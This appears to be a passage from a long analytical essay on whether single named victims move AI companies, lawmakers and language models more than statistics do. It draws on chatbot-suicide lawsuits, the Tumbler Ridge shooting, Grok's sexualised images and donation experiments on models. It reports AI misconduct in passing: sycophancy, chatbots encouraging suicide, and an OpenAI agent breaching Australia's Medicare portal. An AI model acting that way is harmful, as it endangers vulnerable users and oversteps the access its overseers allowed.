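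This decision was not what numbing would predict, since Anthropic based it on the total and didn't need a named victim. But the decision was incomplete because it left out severity. A flattering answer about a medicine or a debt could do more damage than one about a text message, and health questions were more than twice as common as relationship questions. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts cannot show what people did with the advice, and suggests interviewing users afterwards.

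OpenAI's later reports are harder to convert into numbers of people. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50 per cent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company again called such cases "rare", but did not update its 2025 estimate of how many users they involve. An improvement in test scores, like the 65 per cent fall in unwanted responses that OpenAI reported in October 2025, does not show how many people benefited. If 10 per cent of 1.2 million users had been getting a bad reply each week, a 65 per cent fall would spare 78,000 of them, but only 7,800 if the starting share had been 1 per cent.

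The company's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, has a similar gap. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) gives the 15-minute figure as an average and adds that fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers used it for more than three hours at a stretch. That could be nearly 200,000 of every 10 million teenage users. An average is a poor guide to diffuse harm, because the risk may fall mainly on the few who use the product most.

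On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that OpenAI's version for teenagers often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that many of the tests had probably finished before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. The tests used just over a dozen accounts, which is enough to find a possible fault but too few to estimate how many families it affects.

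Outsiders could check these figures better if they could study the underlying conversations. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let partners, including the independent evaluator METR, analyse samples of consumer conversations. The partners still depended on Anthropic, which paid for the work and reviewed every result for quality, privacy and safety before sharing it.

### Numbing, missing measurement or money?

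Psychic numbing is a poor explanation for what OpenAI missed in early 2025, because nobody had counted how many users were affected. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, as the law required, child exploitation. They were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. OpenAI changed its models after it measured the problem, which suggests that the lack of measurement was part of the cause.

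But the company chose what to measure, and in early 2023 it began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. The risk to vulnerable users was known by then. In 2020, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger had tested OpenAI's technology with questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She said some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Numbing might help explain why nobody insisted on counting cases of harm, since people feel little urgency about victims they can't identify. Another possible reason is that a growing business needs to know whether its customers are coming back.

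The evidence for commercial pressure is more direct. In October 2025, the month OpenAI published its figures on distress, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. This goal does not prove that OpenAI accepted more harm, because people may also return to a chatbot that is more useful. The company had also released GPT-5, which flattered users less, and some of them complained that it felt cold. OpenAI quickly withdrew the sycophantic update, but this is weak evidence of concern for either users or the business, because the update was bad for both.

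Giving AI safety staff a version of the federal officials' survey could help distinguish numbing from missing information. They would say how much a company should spend to fix a chatbot fault that harms anywhere from 100 to a million people. Some would see only the rate of harm and the number of users, while others would also see the total number of people harmed and the cost per person helped. If missing information is the main problem, the second group's answers should rise almost in proportion to the number harmed. If their answers still rise only slightly, numbing becomes a more plausible explanation.

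Researchers could test for commercial incentives by comparing safeguards that would prevent equal harm at equal expense but affect use differently. Ending a six-hour conversation reduces engagement, while linking to a crisis line barely does. Numbing should weaken support for both equally, whereas a company protecting its revenue would adopt the link and resist ending long conversations. Internal records of which releases a company blocked, and why, would be even better evidence. The hardest test would be another update that users like, that brings them back more often, and that only a few testers distrust.

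## Have single deaths moved AI companies and lawmakers more than large numbers have?

The best-known changes in how chatbots treat young people followed lawsuits over two teenagers' deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows what followed.

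| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies |
| October 2024 | His mother sues, and Character.AI announces new protections within a day |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue, and Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers three days later |
| January 2025 | A California senator introduces SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| 26 August 2025 | His parents sue, and OpenAI publishes a list of planned safeguards |
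| 16 September 2025 | Parents from both cases testify in the US Senate |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its estimates of how many users show signs of distress |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle |
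| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI |

This looks like the identifiable victim effect, but the families also brought evidence, lawyers and a claim for damages, any of which could lead a company to act even if no one there felt sympathy for the victim.

### From lawsuit to new rules

Neither company announced any change in response to a death until the family sued. Setzer died in February 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued nearly eight months later. Raine's parents sued four and a half months after his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI published a post the same day about making emergency help easier to reach and improving how ChatGPT blocks harmful content.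 The companies may not have known about the deaths before the lawsuits. A lawsuit also threatens a company's money and reputation, so a quick response to one is weak evidence that the company acted out of sympathy.

*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes a claim of strict product liability, which requires the family to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged their son's messages about self-harm and that ChatGPT never ended the conversations, although the company had technology to cut off requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI denies causing his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had suicidal thoughts for years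 before he used it.

The new laws and safeguards of 2025 came before any court had decided whether a chatbot caused either death. Garcia's lawsuit over Setzer's death did not go to trial. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle her case and several others. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

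Setzer's case probably did more than Raine's to produce SB 243. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill about ten weeks before Raine died, and Garcia campaigned for it. The Raines sued about two weeks before the legislature's final votes, so their lawsuit could have added pressure to pass the bill but couldn't have prompted it.

The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users, such as referring them to a crisis line. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot isn't human, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These duties closely match what Garcia said happened to her son. The law requires no protocol for users who become delusional, although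 OpenAI later estimated that hundreds of thousands of users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A law written in response to one death may protect people well from similar deaths but leave out other harms that are just as common.

Public sympathy also had a limited effect on legislation. On the day California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which responded to the deaths of identified people, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have let children use companion chatbots only if harm was not foreseeable. He said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. Two weeks earlier, he had signed SB 53, which addresses AI catastrophes, including mass deaths, although no AI system had caused a disaster of the kind it covers.

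In Washington, Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told a Senate subcommittee about their sons. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would build a system to estimate users' ages. Six weeks later, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. An earlier bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, had failed to pass despite testimony from parents, who lobbied for it with photographs of children who had died after harm on social media. *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the bill passed the Senate in July 2024 with support from both parties but died in the House. Technology companies and civil liberties groups had opposed it, partly on free speech grounds.

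### Where the lawsuits stand now

More families have sued since. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that a California court had combined several cases into one proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Daily Journal (2026), a state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her killing, and a separate federal case concerns his suicide. In April, the federal judge refused to wait for the state court because he doubted that its ruling would settle everything.

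On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The examples range from encouraging suicide and delusions to giving bad tax advice and agents committing computer crimes. A state that sues over misleading claims doesn't usually have to prove that a chatbot killed a particular person, so such a suit can address harm spread thinly over many users.

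On the same day, the campaigning law group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits, after about a dozen earlier ones. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). His case is as specific as Raine's, but it follows many others, so it will be hard to tell whether any later change in ChatGPT is a response to his case, to the other families or to nine state governments.

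### What people knew before each case

To compare the influence of a death with that of a number, we need to know which numbers were public at the time. Before Garcia sued in October 2024, people had warned about companion chatbots, but nobody had published an estimate of how many people they harmed. In February 2023, without waiting for a death, Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer of the chatbot Replika to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The following month, Belgian newspapers reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking about climate change with a chatbot on the app Chai, which had urged him to join it "in paradise". American lawmakers did little in response to either event.

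By the time the Raines sued, New York had passed a law in May 2025 requiring companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, and Utah and Nevada had set limits on mental health chatbots. Common Sense Media had also surveyed more than a thousand American teenagers and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 31 per cent found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to friends. Neither figure measures harm, since a teenager may use and enjoy a chatbot without being harmed.

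Two months after the Raines sued and two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, OpenAI published its estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning. Lawmakers did not have this estimate when they passed the bill, so they could not have ignored it in favour of a named boy. The lawsuit may have prompted OpenAI to publish it. The deaths came before the estimate, but that does not show that the public would have ignored the estimate if it had come out in 2024.

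A company can also change a product without making it safe. When OpenAI launched its teenage version in August 2026, ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) linked the launch to a string of lawsuits. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the service automatically includes anyone its system estimates to be under 18. Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play but that some other protections had got worse, and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for all children. If the institute is right, publicity about named victims has done more to prompt announcements than to protect children.

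### Did a mass shooting change when OpenAI calls the police?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, after its automated system flagged it and staff reviewed it, but the company did not tell the police. Sam Altman later said he was "deeply sorry", and DW reports that the province's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

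Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's staff to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. Justice minister Sean Fraser warned that if the company did not change its rules quickly, "the government's going to be making changes", according to The Logic. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's head of global policy wrote to the government explaining what the company had changed and what it would do next (O'Leary, 2026).

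The most important change seems to predate the shooting. OpenAI had looked for "credible and imminent planning" in the account and found none. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago" because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method and a time. She said that under the newer rules, OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered it today. Global News asked exactly when the rules had changed and did not get an answer. If they changed before February, OpenAI apparently did not re-examine the account it had already closed.

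After the killings, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and further work on its criteria. The shooter had opened a second account, which the company found only after the police released her name. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) stated that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others, and repeated the flexible test from the letter.

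In October, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter. It also said that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past attacks, and that the company would publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. Without one, we can't tell whether referrals rose sharply after the shooting or barely changed.

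A much lower threshold would flag many more innocent people. Suppose 900 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users would flag 810 planners and about 90,000 innocent people, or about 111 innocent people for every planner. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they face the same problem on a smaller scale. People remember the account that led to a massacre but never hear about the thousands of similar conversations that led to nothing. Anyone setting the threshold needs to know how many of those there were.

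British Columbia announced in September that it would sue OpenAI in California for failing to alert the police (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026). The province also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). OpenAI is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

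Eight deaths led a national government to threaten legislation within two weeks, though that is far fewer than the 50 that California's catastrophe law requires. Compassion for the victims must be part of the reason, but the ministers also had a simple accusation to make, because the company had found the account and kept quiet about it.

### Governments that acted without a death

Some AI incidents have moved governments quickly even though nobody died. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and children in photographs. Within days, a researcher counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on the 12th. Two days later, X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing.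 The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, then estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Garcia's lawsuit took almost a year to lead to a California law, while the Grok images brought bans and investigations in about two weeks. Scale probably helped, since the count gave ministers a figure to quote, but there were also identified victims, some of whom described their experiences in public. The simplest explanation for the difference in speed is that the harm from the images was easier to prove. Lawyers can argue for years about whether a chatbot caused a user's death, but a degrading picture made without a woman's consent is itself the harm, and anyone can see where it came from. Regulators also had laws they could apply at once, and blocking a website is quicker than passing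 a statute.

A breach in Australia had even less to do with suffering. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister thought the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government objected to the intrusion itself and to the delay in reporting it. Sympathy for victims, whether one or many, would not be enough to predict this response.

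### The Post Office scandal

The order of events is clearer in a British scandal over ordinary accounting software, because the number of convictions was public for years before the government acted. From 1999, the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted people who ran local post offices, often for thefts that had never happened. A computer system called Horizon had shown false shortfalls in their accounts. Courts convicted more than 900 people. In December 2019, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one day. By then, newspapers were reporting many hundreds of convictions. But the courts heard appeals case by case, and by the end of 2023 they had overturned fewer than 100 convictions.

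On 1 January 2024, the television channel ITV began showing *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama about Alan Bates and others who fought the prosecutions. Nine days later, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to clear the remaining victims. Parliament passed the law in May, and it quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

Neither the number of victims nor the main evidence had changed in those nine days, so the drama almost certainly made a difference. It is less clear that identifying the victims did. The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* had told the stories of seven of them, including Bates, in 2009, and the BBC had broadcast several documentaries since, so names and faces alone were apparently not enough to make Parliament act. The drama brought the victims to millions of viewers, many of whom had not known about the convictions. It also arrived in an election year,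 after the courts had established that the software was at fault, so ministers did not have to argue about causes, as they would after a chatbot user's suicide.

Viewers came to care about a few people, but unlike a donor's gift to Rokia, the law helped everyone in the same position, most of whom never appeared on screen. It cleared people by category without examining each case, and the government accepted that a few guilty people might go free. A story about individuals can lead to a policy for a group if the same remedy suits everyone in it.

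### A name or a plaintiff?

The lawsuit that two Texas families filed against Character.AI in December 2024 is a partial test of whether names matter. The court papers identified the children only by initials. The families alleged, among other things, that a chatbot had encouraged a boy to kill his parents for limiting his screen time. Neither child had died, yet the company announced its separate model for teenagers three days later. It had probably begun work on the model after Garcia sued, so the Texas case may have affected only the timing. Even so, the case suggests that a company can respond quickly to a plaintiff the public cannot name or recognize.

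The Belgian man's death is a contrasting case that points to the same conclusion. His widow spoke to the press, and the details of his final conversations were disturbing, but his death did not lead to anything like SB 243. The reason could be that he was an adult, that newspapers concealed his name, or simply that few American legislators had heard of him.

More fundamentally, comparisons like these are weak because we know about Setzer and Raine through the response their cases drew. Suppose 200 families have equally troubling transcripts, 20 of them sue, and two of the lawsuits help to change a law. Someone who studies only those two will conclude that a single death is very powerful, although a family's chance of helping to change the law was one in 100. Families who never found the transcripts, or who could not bear to make them public, do not appear in the record.

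A fairer study would begin with deaths chosen before anyone knew what would follow. In England and Wales, coroners must write a public report when an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths, and the organisation that receives it has 56 days to reply. Researchers could collect every report that mentions an online product and record whether the company changed anything. They could compare deaths that received press coverage with similar deaths that did not, and cases where the family sued with cases where it didn't. If companies changed their products after lawsuits but not after equally well-publicised deaths where the family didn't sue, legal risk would be the better explanation. The psychological explanation would be favoured if photographs and press coverage had a strong effect even when families never sued.

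Naming the victims is unlikely to explain the response to the existing cases on its own. In large experiments, adding a name and a photograph to an appeal hardly changes how much people give. Each of these cases also involved a child, whom few people blame for what happened, transcripts of what the chatbot had said, and a single company to accuse. The company's officials knew that failing to act after a publicised death would look far worse than failing to act on a percentage. These features would attract attention even if readers valued every life equally.

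### Should lawmakers act on a few tragic cases?

Jess Miers, a law professor, and Ray Yeh, a law student, argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that such laws are likely to do harm, and that a small number of tragic stories have led legislators to overlook the much larger number of people whom chatbots help. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek treatment. Some fear for their jobs, and others fear that a crisis line will send the police. They can talk to a chatbot at any time without being judged.

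Miers and Yeh expect companies that face lawsuits to protect themselves with crude rules. A chatbot may recite a crisis line's number at the first sign of sadness, or end the conversation just after the user has confided in it. They say this can deepen shame and push people towards places with less oversight. They also object to a New York bill that would keep chatbots out of discussions suited to licensed professionals. They propose a legal shield for developers, similar to the one that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

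The harm they describe is plausible but would be hard to see, because nobody can identify the people who would have confided in a chatbot and did not. The victims of an overcautious rule are therefore even more anonymous than the users whom chatbots hurt. But their evidence for the benefits of chatbots is weak. In one study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, 30 people said it had helped them to avoid suicide. In another, 13 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92 per cent of those found it helpful. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the chatbot, and people can like advice that is bad for them. Surveys also miss anyone who died, while lawsuits leave out people whom a chatbot helped to stay alive, since they have no reason to sue.

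Parents and child-safety groups see single cases as evidence of a fault in the product. Tech Justice Law's statement accompanying the Raines' lawsuit, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), blamed unsafe design. The family's lawyers promised to show that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). J. B. Branch makes a broader argument in *Issues in Science and Technology*, attributing cases from several companies to a common practice of making companion chatbots seem human and affectionate to keep people talking. On this view, a lonely teenager who dies is an extreme example of a dependence that the same design encourages in many others.

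According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That weakness could affect anyone who talks to the chatbot for hours, so a strong reaction to Raine's death can be rational for the same reason as a strong reaction to the first accident in a new type of power plant. The company later built tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Without a case like Raine's, it might have kept testing short exchanges that its models handled well.

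One death can reveal a fault, but it can't show how common the fault is or which remedy would work. Branch would prefer a ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors, and otherwise proposes independent audits, insurance requirements and trained staff who step into dangerous conversations. The possibility of a shared fault is enough to justify an audit. But a ban would also remove whatever help the chatbots give, so its supporters need evidence about all the teenagers who use them, including those who are better off. For the same reason, Miers and Yeh need better evidence before they ask for a liability shield that could leave a family like the Raines with no claim even if a company ignored a fault it knew about.

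From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high count could mean that a chatbot correctly identified many people in danger, or that it gave out the crisis line whenever a user said something sad. The law does not require companies to find out what happened to those users afterwards.

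## Do AI models favour the single named victim?

Companies and agencies can use language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to read reports their staff have no time for. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) lists medical triage, grant evaluation and content moderation among the uses. Suppose an agency receives 5,000 reports of harm a month, a model scores each for urgency, and staff read only the top 100. If the model gives a mother's account of her son's death a nine and a hospital's table of 300 similar cases a seven, staff may never see the table. Psychic numbing could then affect the agency's decisions even if every official valued lives equally.

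What models write also influences people. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries were more positive.

A model's values can affect even its numerical estimates. In an example from *Value Leakage* (2026), a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 how many black spots there are on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a good cause would get money if the answer was under 40 million. The model wrote that it should ignore this. In its working, it reached estimates of 54 million, 52.6 million and 41 million, but its final answer was 36 million. A model's values could similarly skew its estimate of how many people a product has harmed.

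### Sixteen models and five dollars

Raiyan ran ten experiments on 16 models in March and April 2026, with 51,955 trials in total. In most of them, the model had an imaginary $5 and chose how many whole dollars to donate. The first experiment reused the text of the letters about Rokia and African hunger, with some variations but no photograph. On average, models gave $4.06 to a named child and $3.79 to victims described by statistics.

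This is an effect of *d* = 0.22. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen gift to the named child would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to the statistical victims about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

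Raiyan describes this as about twice the human effect, citing the figure of 0.10 that Lee and Feeley found for one identified victim. But their 0.10 is a correlation, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.20. The models' average bias is therefore close to the human effect before correction for publication bias. It is larger only if the corrected human figure, which is almost zero, is right.

The average also hides large differences between models:

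| Model | Named child | Statistics | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

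Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones. It also wasn't very stable. Kimi K2.5's score rests on only 35 trials, compared with 130 for most of the others. Some scores also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. GPT-5.2 favoured the named child at a temperature of zero (0.44) and the statistical victims at a higher one (−1.57). GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse, going from −0.39 to 2.64. Across all the models, the effect was 0.24 in the 876 trials at zero but only 0.10 in the 2,850 trials at the higher temperature.

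A large *d* can also come from a small difference in money. Claude Opus 4.6's answers varied so little that a gap of five cents produced a *d* of −0.30. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the full $5 every time, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have favoured anyone if it had had a larger budget.

### Does training make the bias worse?

Meta released Llama 3 70B in two versions. The base model was trained only to predict text, while the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow requests and give answers that people like. The effect was 0.47 in the base model and 1.38 in the tuned one. Raiyan suggests that the further training amplifies the bias because the people who rate answers reward warm, sympathetic ones.

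However, the gap in dollars barely grew, from 86 cents to 99. *D* nearly tripled mainly because the tuned model's answers varied less. That model gave more to everyone, and gave the named child $5 every time. Raiyan acknowledges that the two versions may also differ in training data and in other ways. The smaller Llama 3 8B doesn't help settle the question, because its tuned version always gave $5 and its base version often failed to answer in the required format.

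### Asking a model to think first

Another experiment tested whether models become less biased when they reason before answering. Some received no instruction to reason, and others received one of three:

| Instruction | Named child | Statistics | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
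| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled the effect. Raiyan attributes this to each sympathetic sentence leading the model to write another, but this is a guess, because the study did not analyse the reasoning. The instruction also told models to consider the most effective use of the money, so they may have been weighing effectiveness, as some of the people who donated to Rokia may have done.

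Utilitarian reasoning, which asks how to do the most good overall, removed the gap mainly by raising gifts to the statistical victims by 40 cents, whereas doing arithmetic first had only made people give less to Rokia. This is useful to anyone writing instructions for a model. But giving about the same to one child as to millions of people is still far from proportional to the number of victims.

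It is harder to tell whether models trained to reason are less biased. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, favoured the statistical victims, while the same company's general model, DeepSeek-V3, favoured the named child (0.75). But GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons before it answers, had one of the largest effects in favour of the named child.

Warning a model about the bias did not help. Raiyan gave the models the lesson about Jessica McClure that had led people to give less to Rokia. The models gave the named child as much as before but cut gifts to the statistical victims by 18 cents, so the gap grew from 36 cents to 54. The models nearly always described the identifiable victim effect correctly when Raiyan asked them about it. An effect of 0.27 remained even when the models were told that favouring identifiable victims is irrational and that they should be consistent.

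### From one victim to three million

Raiyan also varied the number of hungry children from one to three million. The average gift fell 28 per cent, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, or roughly 14 cents for each tenfold increase in the number of children. Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, but when the total amount given falls as the number of victims rises, the correct term is compassion fade.

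The evidence for compassion fade is weaker than it looks. The text about one victim described "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the larger groups had no names or ages, so the missing details could explain some of the drop in gifts. The number of children also explained only 6 per cent of the variation in gifts. Llama 3 70B gave much less as the number rose, but the number had no effect on how much Qwen3-235B and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B gave.

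A fairer comparison comes from the experiment modelled on Kogut and Ritov's, with one sick child or eight. When the models had no identifying details, they gave $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight. When they read a full description of every child, the gap nearly disappeared, with $3.60 for one and $3.59 for eight. The details raised gifts to the group more than gifts to the single child, which is the opposite of the singularity effect. As with human donors, giving the same amount for one child as for eight fits an extreme form of psychophysical numbing.

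A name alone did not make models more generous. In another experiment, Raiyan added details about a single child one at a time. Stating the child's age raised the average gift by 38 cents, but adding her sex, name and home town lowered it to $3.27. The average rose again, to $3.62, only when the models read a full story about her life and illness. The models seem to respond to a story about a child in danger, whether or not other children face the same danger.

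### What the donations can tell us

A model gives up nothing when it donates imaginary money, so it isn't clear what these gifts measure. In nine of the ten experiments, Raiyan told the model that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that followed this instruction well would imitate human bias even if it showed none when sorting reports. The texts also closely follow a famous experiment that was probably described in the models' training data.

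The 51,955 trials are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because asking one model the same question 100 times tells us less than asking 100 people. For general claims about AI, the sample size is closer to 16, the number of models tested. The results may also depend on the exact wording of the questions. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research in which minor differences in phrasing affected models' moral decisions far more than people's. The models in that research endorsed altruistic acts, such as donating, more often than people did, which may help explain why some of Raiyan's models gave $5 to everyone.

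### Do models save the larger group?

Most models save the larger group when they must choose between two groups of people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models on thousands of scenarios in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. When humans decided, being in the larger group raised the chance of being saved by about 60 percentage points. The increase was over 90 points for GPT-4 and about 70 for most GPT-4o models. PaLM 2 and Llama 3.1 8B tended to save the smaller group.

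*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) finds that larger models and models that reason tend to make choices closer to human ones. Its measure of closeness combines nine factors, including age and sex, so it doesn't show whether these models respond better to the number of people at risk. A model like GPT-4 could even move closer to humans by giving less weight to the size of the group.

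These choices show which group a model prefers, but not by how much. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tries to measure how strong such preferences are by asking models to choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. The value the models placed on *N* lives often fitted a logarithmic curve, *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second increase is 100 times larger. The curve flattens but never falls, so the result fits psychophysical numbing and contradicts compassion fade.

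The curve may exaggerate the numbing. The method infers value from how reliably a model picks one option over another. A model that valued every life equally could still distinguish 10,000 from 1,000 only as reliably as 100 from 10, and so choose the larger number equally often in both cases.

Results from moral dilemmas can also depend on how the prompt is worded. An earlier study found that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reworded the prompt to remove misleading framing and make a memorised answer less likely, and GPT-4o then chose to save more people 99 to 100 per cent of the time. In the footbridge version, where saving the group means pushing someone to their death, OpenAI's reasoning models gave the utilitarian answer only 43 and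 71 per cent of the time on some prompts.

Attention to the single victim may make models less accepting of sacrificing one person for others. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models judged moral dilemmas alone or after discussion in groups of two or three. They rated such sacrifices as slightly less acceptable when their arguments emphasised harm, perhaps because those arguments focused on the person who would die.

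### One case at a time

Models, like the federal officials, respond better to the size of a problem when they can compare options. An early informal test, *Does Chat GPT display scope insensitivity?*, asked GPT-3.5 how much a company should spend on a problem affecting some percentage of its staff. The model gave the same answer for every percentage above 25 when each question came in a separate chat, but its answers rose with the percentage when the questions came in a single chat.

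Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found the same pattern in a much larger study of money rather than lives. They asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. In two models they tested in detail, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, ratings grew with the sum raised to a power of between about 0.16 and 0.20 when each sum came in a separate prompt. At 0.2, a prize 100 times as large gets a rating only 2.5 times as high. When all the sums appeared together, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is nearly proportional. The flattening was also strong in a base model, so instruction tuning can't be its only cause.

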